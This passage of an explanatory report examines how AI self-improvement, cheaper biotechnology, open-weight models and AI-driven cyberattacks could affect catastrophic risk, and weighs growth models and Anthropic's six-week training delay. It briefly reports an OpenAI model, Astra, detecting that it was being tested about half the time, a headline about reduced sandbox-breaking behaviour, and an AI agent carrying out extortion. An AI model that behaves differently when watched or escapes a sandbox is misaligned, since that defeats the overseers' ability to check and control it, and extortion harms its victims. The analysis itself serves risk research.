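In the third row, the explosion slows down, with each doubling taking longer than the last. After 15 doublings, growth is back to its old pace, which more chips and other inputs then sustain. The thousandfold rise still comes more than two years earlier than it otherwise would, and well before it does in a true explosion that starts without a jump. Returns below 1 therefore don't guarantee a slow or safe transition.

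An explosion that fizzles out also leaves little time to prepare. Suppose it takes six months to develop and install a defence against each new kind of attack. On the existing trend, ability roughly triples in that time. In the third row, it grows more than 200-fold, so the defence may be out of date before anyone can use it.

But if the hazard depends on passing a single threshold, the loop makes much less difference to the long-run risk. In the earlier example, the hazard rises from 0.1% to 1% a year after a thousandfold improvement. Reaching that threshold in 3 months instead of 36 adds only about 2.5 percentage points to the cumulative risk. An explosion makes an early catastrophe likely only if the hazard keeps growing with ability and defences fail to keep up.

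The date of full automation is also very uncertain. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Anthropic's AI research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Both dates could slip if AI's judgment improves more slowly than its coding. Companies could also decide to wait, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

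Faster software would speed up only some of the steps towards a catastrophe. A cyberattack could become more dangerous as soon as a better AI model is available, but growing a pathogen would still take materials and time. If such physical steps limit how fast the hazard grows, the 50% dates in the table are too early, even if software improves as fast as predicted.

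## Does cheaper technology put mass harm within more people's reach?

The need for materials and laboratory work also limits how many people could cause a catastrophe. In the models of Sotos and of Shovelain and Turchin, the number of dangerous actors grows at a steady rate, which Shovelain and Turchin take from Moore's law. That assumption is fair if cost is the main obstacle, but if something else is, prices can fall for decades without creating many new actors. Biotechnology, hacking and nuclear weapons have differed greatly in this respect.

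### Reading DNA and making DNA

The price of reading DNA has fallen faster than any other in biology. Reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses records from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The fall was uneven, and new machines in 2008 brought a decade's worth of savings in one year. The official series ends in 2022, but the sequencing company Complete Genomics has since claimed a price below $100 in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024).

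Reading a genome harms nobody, but building a pathogen from its genetic sequence requires making DNA, and the price of making DNA has fallen much more slowly than the price of reading it. The table gives the price of making DNA per base pair, which is one "letter" of the genetic code.

| | Earlier price | Latest price | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | $95 million (2001) | about $500 (2022) | 1.2 years |
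| Making a gene, per base pair | $0.34 (2014) | $0.11 (2026) | 7.4 years |

The supplier GenScript reported the 2014 price, which the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson discusses in *On DNA and Transistors*. The 2026 price is the median of four suppliers' advertised rates in BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates*. The real decline may have been even slower, because Carlson thought the 2014 figure was about double the true price, which would lengthen the halving time to 19 years, and because customers in 2026 almost never get the advertised rate.

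The forecast depends heavily on which price curve is used. The earlier example starts with 100 groups that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The median wait is about 10 years if the number of groups doubles as fast as the price of reading DNA halves, and 45 years if it doubles as fast as the price of genes halves.

Lower prices also haven't given more people access to the best machines. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* describes a sequencing machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year, far more than a small laboratory needs. Carlson found that no new instruments for making DNA had come onto the market since 2008, although companies must have built much better ones for their own use. Most people therefore order cheap DNA from suppliers, who can check the order and the customer.

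### Novices in a free laboratory

Someone still has to do the laboratory work. Biologists traditionally learn the skills for it, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated, from someone who already has them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace that teacher. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were given eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease.

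Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% to complete them with AI and 12% without it.

Nobody in the trial had to pay for equipment or materials, yet 94% failed. This is good evidence that cheap equipment alone would not make many more people capable of the work. A real project would be harder, because Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

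The trial is weaker evidence about AI. With only nine successes, it had about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the trial tracked. A one-time 1.4-fold increase in the number of capable people is about half a doubling. If that number were already doubling every two years, the increase would bring a catastrophe forward by about one year, and a 2.6-fold increase by nearly three.

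### How far the result applies to newer models

AI companies have become more concerned about biology since the trial ended. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. OpenAI also has two thresholds, and it found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model trained for biology, met the first but not the second.

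These judgements don't contradict the trial. One of the models used in the trial was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had switched on stronger protections for it as a precaution, because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. The trial suggests that the help was modest at the time. By September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model could provide such help, but that is a judgement about what a model could do, whereas the trial counted people who finished the work.

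The details of the trial are less reassuring than its main result. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial supports the claim that cheap equipment isn't enough, but it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice.

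AI may also help experts more than beginners. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it was much less clear than before whether the model fell short of the higher threshold. In the growth models, helping well-resourced attackers makes existing actors more dangerous, while helping beginners adds new actors. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision from outside Anthropic, asked for new tests of the higher threshold and for independent assessments.

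For now, access restrictions limit the use of these models for biology more than price does. The public version of Anthropic's November 2026 model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens but blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organizations that want the unrestricted version, Mythos 5.2, have to apply and pass a check. A company can keep such restrictions even as its model gets cheaper.

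### Models that anyone can download

That barrier becomes much less effective once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

Open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by an estimated four to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months since January 2026 for general ability, and six to seven months for hacking as of October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a hacking gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six months on public ones. The secret tests may be more reliable, because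 developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, the average cost was $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. V4-Pro did much worse in long simulated attacks, so an attacker wouldn't get this saving on every task.

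If open-weight models stay six months behind restricted ones, the public gets a dangerous ability six months after restricted models reach it, and the ability then improves just as quickly. Defenders can use those months to prepare. If open-weight models also trail by four to ten months in biology, one that matches Mythos 5's abilities in that field would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. Those dates are unreliable, because AISI cautions that its results for hacking can't be applied to other fields.

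### The rise in cyberattacks

Hacking requires no laboratory or rare materials, and software can do nearly all of the work. If falling prices create more attackers, the effect should appear first in hacking.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents. Attackers combined programs meant for testing a company's defences with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to restricted ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar kinds of weakness but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

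Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to a regulator, which received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October, to roughly nine times the average for April to June.

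This growth was much faster than the growth in AI's hacking ability. UK ministers wrote in April that this ability was doubling about every four months, as Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.4-fold between mid-May and early October. One explanation is that AI agents became good enough for many attackers to use at around the same time.

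But reports of breaches don't show exactly how many attackers there are. One person with an AI agent can attack many companies, and one break-in at a cloud provider can lead all its customers to report breaches. *Double Trouble*, an article on the website Nippon.com, describes AI as the likely cause of many of the breaches, but the published figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. A research institute that counted incidents independently found a smaller increase, 138%, between September and October, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times*.

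According to the same article, Japan had about half as many reported incidents per person as the United States between January and September, but 43% more in October. Attackers in both countries could use the same AI models, so cheap AI can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps Japanese companies had weaker defences, or attackers happened to concentrate on them.

Even so, this is the clearest case so far of cheaper technology increasing the number of dangerous actors. Security specialist Crystal Morin's company uncovered an extortion attack carried out by an AI agent, and she told Axios that someone with no relevant skills could now potentially run a similar operation. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) also describes signs of inexperience in the attack, including a payment address that the AI may have invented.

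The new attacks have mostly done limited damage. Of Japan's 830 reports, 588 involved fewer than 100,000 people and only 22 involved a million or more. The more dangerous attacks still come largely from governments. The head of the NCSC said that about 75% of the incidents affecting critical UK infrastructure in the year to May 2026 were probably linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. None of these attacks came close to a global catastrophe. The Japanese figures show more frequent harm but don't show greater harm per attacker, so Hanson's complaint that nobody has shown small groups doing more damage over time still holds.

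Ordinary defences would stop most of these attacks. According to the UK ministers, most successful ones exploit outdated software, weak passwords or missing backups. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report describes AI as exposing weaknesses that organizations had neglected for years. If organizations fix these weaknesses, the number of people able to do harm could fall again even if the price of AI stays the same.

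Defenders can use AI too. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each generation of Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. But Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of the previous version, so many had remained. Fixes also have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

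### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to the idea that dangerous technology spreads as it ages. The United States built the first bombs in 1945, and 81 years later only nine states have them. The most recent, North Korea, held its first test in 2006. If the number of nuclear states had doubled every two years, it would have passed today's total number of countries, about 195, by around 1960.

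People at the time expected the number of nuclear powers to grow much faster than it did. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven.

The scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium explains much of this. The United States spent most of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion on plants to make them. Scientific knowledge has spread widely since then, and the computers that designers use have become billions of times cheaper, but neither change provides the material.

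Cost is only one reason states don't build nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could afford them but have chosen not to build them, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Many states rely on an ally's weapons for protection, or judge that a bomb would bring sanctions and encourage their neighbours to build one too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly every state without them has promised not to acquire them and accepts international inspections. The scarcity of materials makes this much easier to enforce, because inspectors can watch a limited number of plants and account for what goes in and out. The treaty did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

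The number of nuclear states is also a poor guide to the total danger, because two states were enough to make a global catastrophe possible. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly through decisions made in Washington and Moscow.

### When the number of actors follows the price

The number of dangerous actors is likely to rise as prices fall if cost is the last obstacle for people who want to do harm and nobody can control who gets the cheaper product. Hacking with open-weight models comes closest to meeting both conditions. Governments control the scarce materials needed for nuclear weapons, and most states don't want a bomb. In biology, suppliers and AI companies can still refuse customers, and most beginners fail even when the equipment is free.

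A fall in one price also matters less if the others stay the same. Suppose a dangerous project costs $100,000, half for equipment and half for skilled help. If only the price of equipment halves every two years, the project will still cost about $52,000 after ten years. Under the power law that Shovelain and Turchin use for wealth, the number of people able to afford it would grow a little less than threefold. If both prices halved every two years, that number would grow about 250-fold.

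AI could also lower the cost of skilled help, and the effect could be sudden. Suppose that 100 groups can already cause a catastrophe, each with the same 1 in 100,000 yearly risk as before, while another 9,900 could afford the equipment but lack the skill. If AI removed the need for skill in year 10, the total hazard would jump from 0.1% to 10% a year. The median date of catastrophe would be year 17, about the same as if the number of groups had doubled every two years from the start. If AI removed the need for skill only in year 30, the median would be year 37. In this case the date depends on when AI can replace the missing skill, which equipment prices don't indicate.

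## If growth slows or stops, is catastrophe later, less likely or neither?

In the earlier example, 100 groups each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their number doubles every two years. The median wait for a catastrophe is 16 years if growth continues without limit, about 175 years if it stops after four years, and 29 years if it stops after ten. The last column of the table shows what happens if growth only slows, to one doubling every ten years.

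| Growth stops or slows after | Groups by then | Yearly risk by then | Median wait if growth stops | Median wait if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 | 0.1% | 693 years | 56 years |
| 2 years | 200 | 0.2% | 347 years | 48 years |
| 4 years | 400 | 0.4% | 175 years | 41 years |
| 6 years | 800 | 0.8% | 90 years | 34 years |
| 8 years | 1,600 | 1.6% | 49 years | 27 years |
| 10 years | 3,200 | 3.2% | 29 years | 22 years |

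Each extra two years of growth roughly halves the wait for a catastrophe, so the length of the wait depends on the level at which growth stops. Limits on money and electricity may slow the growth of computing power by about 2030. If access to dangerous technology slowed at the same time, the four-year row would apply, and the wait would depend heavily on whether growth then stopped or only slowed.

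A plateau in this model doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely in the long run. The groups still take the same risk every year, so one of them eventually causes it. But an earlier plateau makes the catastrophe much less likely within a fixed period. The cumulative risk over the first hundred years is 32% if growth stops after four years and 95% if it stops after ten.

If the danger comes from malice rather than accidents, stopping growth can make catastrophe less likely, not just later. If one person in a million is destructive and the number of people with access levels off at 3,200, the total risk is at most about 0.3%, as long as the same people keep their access.

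Access to a technology can also keep spreading after the technology stops improving. Open-weight AI models trail the best restricted ones by about four to ten months, so today's most advanced abilities could reach the public within a year even if the leading companies stopped improving their models now. After that, defenders would face a fixed set of abilities. If growth in the example stopped after four years and defences then halved the risk every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 6%.

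### Living with a technology and developing a new one

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to examine whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. Nuclear arsenals create state risk because a war could break out in any year that they exist. Bostrom's urn, in which each new invention is a ball drawn, illustrates transition risk. Stopping progress completely is the safest choice if all risk is transition risk, but if all risk is state risk, it leaves a constant hazard that makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

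Under state risk, the total hazard is the sum, over all levels of technology, of

hazard at that level × time spent there

Faster progress reduces the time spent at each stage of technology. Suppose technology has to pass through five stages with yearly hazards of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, after which the world is perfectly safe. The table gives the cumulative risk.

| Path | After 15 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Ever |
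|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years per stage | 3.4% | 10.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Five years per stage | 7.7% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Ten years per stage, stopping at the third | 3.4% | 10.4% | 30.2% | 100% |
| Staying at the first stage | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 100% |

The faster path looks worse than the slower one for the first 25 years but is safer after that. Staying at the first stage is eventually fatal, but it is safest for the next 50 years because the median time to catastrophe there is 693 years. People could therefore accept the same numbers and still disagree about growth, depending on whether they care about this century or the very distant future.

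Speed helps only if there is a safe stage to reach. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress only makes it happen sooner. Thorstad has objected that people who believe in a temporary "time of perils" mostly don't give strong reasons for their claim that it will end.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting the danger to fall is that safety is a luxury. In their model,

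consumption = A × x

hazard = δ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, by spending it on protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The exponent α measures how quickly danger rises with technology, β measures how strongly these sacrifices reduce danger, and δ is a constant.

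In the example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they instead keep consumption where it was, x falls by half, which cuts the doubled hazard by three-quarters, to half its original level. A society that puts all its gains into safety can therefore become safer without consuming less.

Whether a society wants to give up consumption for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1.5, as in the example, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone who is twice as rich. Poor societies gain a lot from new technology and have less to lose, so they accept the danger. As people get richer, further consumption matters less and the future they could lose is worth more, so they sacrifice more for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then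 falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe is about 0.1% today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from now on is about 65%. They chose several of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the numbers are not a forecast. With the same values, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so the time of perils lasts for centuries.

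Speed also helps only a little in this example. An instant ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When faster growth doesn't help

The argument fails if β is no larger than α, because people then can't reduce the hazard without cutting consumption, and a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing. It also fails if γ is 1 or less, because people then value extra consumption so highly that the hazard either settles at a constant rate or falls too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

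Slow growth can be as fatal as no growth. With the example's values, technology that grew as a power of time instead of exponentially would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for survival to be possible. Linear growth, like the productivity growth that Philippon describes, would be far too slow.

Bad policy is probably the most important exception. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. If technology improves slowly enough, the total hazard is finite and civilization has a chance of surviving. If technology speeds up enough to outpace the safety measures, a catastrophe becomes certain. Laws, treaties and international institutions may well develop on their own schedules, in which case faster technological growth would do harm.

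Progress may also speed up less evenly than the model assumes. The model's result applies to an acceleration that advances every relevant technology together, not to one that advances the ability to engineer viruses without also advancing vaccines.

For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on another exponent, ζ. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts. The total hazard is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, each invention carries the same danger however quickly the next one follows, so speed doesn't change the total. Doubling the speed raises the total hazard by 41% when ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29% when ζ is 0.5.

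A value of ζ above 1 is plausible if people need time to understand each invention before the next one arrives. Safety spending can compensate, because a planner who sees more danger spends more to reduce it. Once that spending has begun, if β is 2 and γ is 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard for any ζ below 5 instead of only below 1. But this assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment in a laboratory protects only that laboratory.

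The main conclusion has survived several revisions, though its wording has become more cautious. According to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Aschenbrenner's 2020 version had inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology, and favoured faster growth only in some scenarios. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's 2024 working paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, states that optimal policy produces the Kuznets curve "under broad conditions". The December 2024 version says only that optimal policy "can yield" the curve, and its abstract limits the claim to accelerations that affect all sectors equally. Thorstad criticized an earlier draft's model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model avoids the objection.

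Some evidence suggests that rich societies buy more safety. Clancy reports that health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects people from ordinary illness and accidents. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the total, because many other efforts also reduce the risk, but they acknowledge that some researchers argue actual policy is far from optimal.

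### Faster science and the time of perils

In Clancy's main model, faster science makes the time of perils start sooner. Clancy considers separately whether it could also make that period end sooner. Suppose the period adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Starting it a year earlier then adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk if the end date stays the same. If faster science also made the period end a year earlier, the total would stay the same, and if it ended two years earlier, the total would fall.

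Clancy describes how the period of danger could start earlier without ending earlier. A philanthropist might speed up academic biology while AI companies, working independently, develop the technology that will eventually protect people from engineered viruses. The weapons would then arrive earlier, with no change in when the protection arrives.

Clancy then compares these dangers with the health and income that science brings. If nothing could end civilization, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers raised the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. That is roughly 12 million extra deaths a year at today's population. Both superforecasters and subject experts expect far fewer.

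Extinction risk makes the answer much less certain, because the experts' estimate of the yearly risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. If the experts are right, then in one version of the model faster science is harmful if the long-run future is valued at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, the future would have to be valued at vastly more than that for faster science to be harmful. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

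### When nobody can buy safety any more

*The Economics of p(doom)* considers what happens if AI takes over the world's main decisions. Extinction might not follow immediately. The danger could build up in the background for a long time before a chance event triggers extinction, or the AI could cause it after gaining some new ability.

Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, starting at zero and rising by 0.1 percentage points with each tenfold rise in consumption. If consumption grows by 3% a year, the median wait for a catastrophe is about 330 years. If a fully automated economy grows by 25% a year, it is about 120 years. Stopping growth would keep the hazard from rising but would not reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument does not apply here, because the hazard never falls and faster growth only brings the catastrophe forward.

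Although their conclusions differ, both papers find that extra wealth eventually adds little to human welfare, while extinction would end it entirely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that a rich society spends heavily on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop such AI at all if nobody could eliminate the extinction risk. The important difference is that a takeover would be irreversible, so people would have to buy safety beforehand instead of spending more as the danger rose.

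### A head start on an accelerating curve

If growth is super-exponential, a small boost to the economy today does little to bring forward the date when output would become infinite. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and current growth of 3.7% a year, that date is about 50 years away, and making the economy 1% larger today brings it about three months closer. In reality, growth would level off at some physical limit, and after that the three-month head start would no longer make the economy any richer.

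Dangerous levels of technology would also arrive about three months earlier. The world would still pass through all of them and spend no less time at any level above the current one. If the risk of catastrophe at the current level is 0.1% a year, skipping three months there reduces the total risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

A lasting change in the growth rate matters more. If growth at every future level of output were 10% faster (4% a year now instead of 3.7%), the infinite date would come about four and a half years earlier. Destroying 10% of world output would delay it by about three years, and destroying half would delay it by about 23.

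### Disasters that halt progress

A moderate disaster might prevent a larger one by stopping research before anyone develops the more dangerous technology. But a disaster big enough to do this would probably be a global catastrophe itself. The 1918 influenza pandemic was not big enough, since the world economy still grew enormously over the following decades.

Survivors would also face the same dangers again when they rebuilt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

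Suppose that each attempt to get through the dangerous period has a 7% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, a 63% chance of success and a 30% chance of a smaller disaster that sends the world back to the start. If the odds stay the same on every attempt, the smaller disasters delay the outcome, but the eventual chance of an existential catastrophe is 10%, the same as it would be without them.

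A setback reduces the eventual risk only if people handle the next attempt better. If the first setback permanently lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% on attempts that don't end in another setback, the eventual risk would be 8.5%. If it left institutions weaker and doubled that chance to 20%, the eventual risk would be 13%.

Disasters can also combine, so a setback doesn't always protect against something worse. For example, suppose a severe pandemic and a severe cyberattack each have a 1% chance of happening per year, and the world needs five years to recover from either. If the two are independent, one strikes during recovery from the other about once in a thousand years. If whichever comes first triples the chance of the other, perhaps because hospitals and power companies have lost staff, this happens about three times as often.

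### Six weeks or three days?

Companies can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress fell short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

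The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presented an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's model gave a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The group thought this was slightly too low.

Much of the difference arises because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued. Researchers can keep using existing models to write code, run small experiments and improve algorithms. If the missing model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for six weeks would slow research by about two and a half days. This example is an illustration, not the AI Futures Project's own calculation, but it shows how a long delay in one step can have such a small effect on overall progress.

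Progress during the wait can also make the postponed model better. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency grows sixfold a year, and at that rate six weeks of research would let the same chips do about 23% more useful training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and therefore prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying their training. Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to offset some but by no means all of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

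The estimate also depends on which model is dangerous. If it is the one Anthropic has delayed, the six-week delay could postpone the danger by nearly six weeks. If it is a model several generations later, developers can start training it almost on schedule, because nearly all the research it requires will have continued during the delay.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project were also measuring different things. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead even if it hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears. Other companies are still training models, and one of them may build that system first.

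### Waiting before using each new model

A repeated delay has a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In the next table, the first two delay columns are Lifland's median estimates, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

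| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delay can exceed the waiting period because each late model slows the research that produces the next one. It is still modest because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

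If American AI companies slow down, foreign competitors may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the American companies. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy. A slowdown across the US industry could therefore delay dangerous systems by more than it would if Chinese progress were fully independent. If only Anthropic slowed down, Chinese companies would still have plenty of other American models to learn from.

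### What a delay has to achieve

A delay in which nothing else changes postpones the danger without reducing it. Under state risk it adds a little danger, because the world spends longer at its present level of technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a one-year standstill adds 0.001 to a total future hazard of about 0.43. Work done during that year would offset the increase if it reduced the later danger by about a quarter of one percent. Their model therefore gives a reason to avoid delays in which nothing is done about the danger, but only a weak reason to avoid delays used to reduce it. They support targeted safety measures that slow general progress very little.

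According to UA.News, Anthropic has used the time partly to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to teams working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Better security means fewer groups could obtain a dangerous model, and better alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) makes each copy less dangerous. If the engineers stay in their new jobs, the effects on safety and the pace of progress could last beyond the six weeks.

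A central disagreement is over how much extra time would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and they calculate that the proposed waiting periods would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China because the US lead is much shorter. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the US and China both pause for a couple of years while they prepare for safer development. The article compares the plan's picture of cooperation between world leaders to a fairy tale.

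Some preparation can begin before any pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development deliberately. They wanted the option of slowing down to buy time for security and oversight, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Without such tools, a company that slows down risks losing customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

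For test results to reduce risk during a delay, they must also be able to change what happens next. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it despite their doubts, though the pause may still have reduced the risk through better security.

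Anthropic alone will decide whether it has made enough progress to resume training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the original start date or the new one. It accepts that a delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, which would let outsiders check the dates and the safety work.

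## What dates and probabilities do forecasters give, and how much turns on growth?

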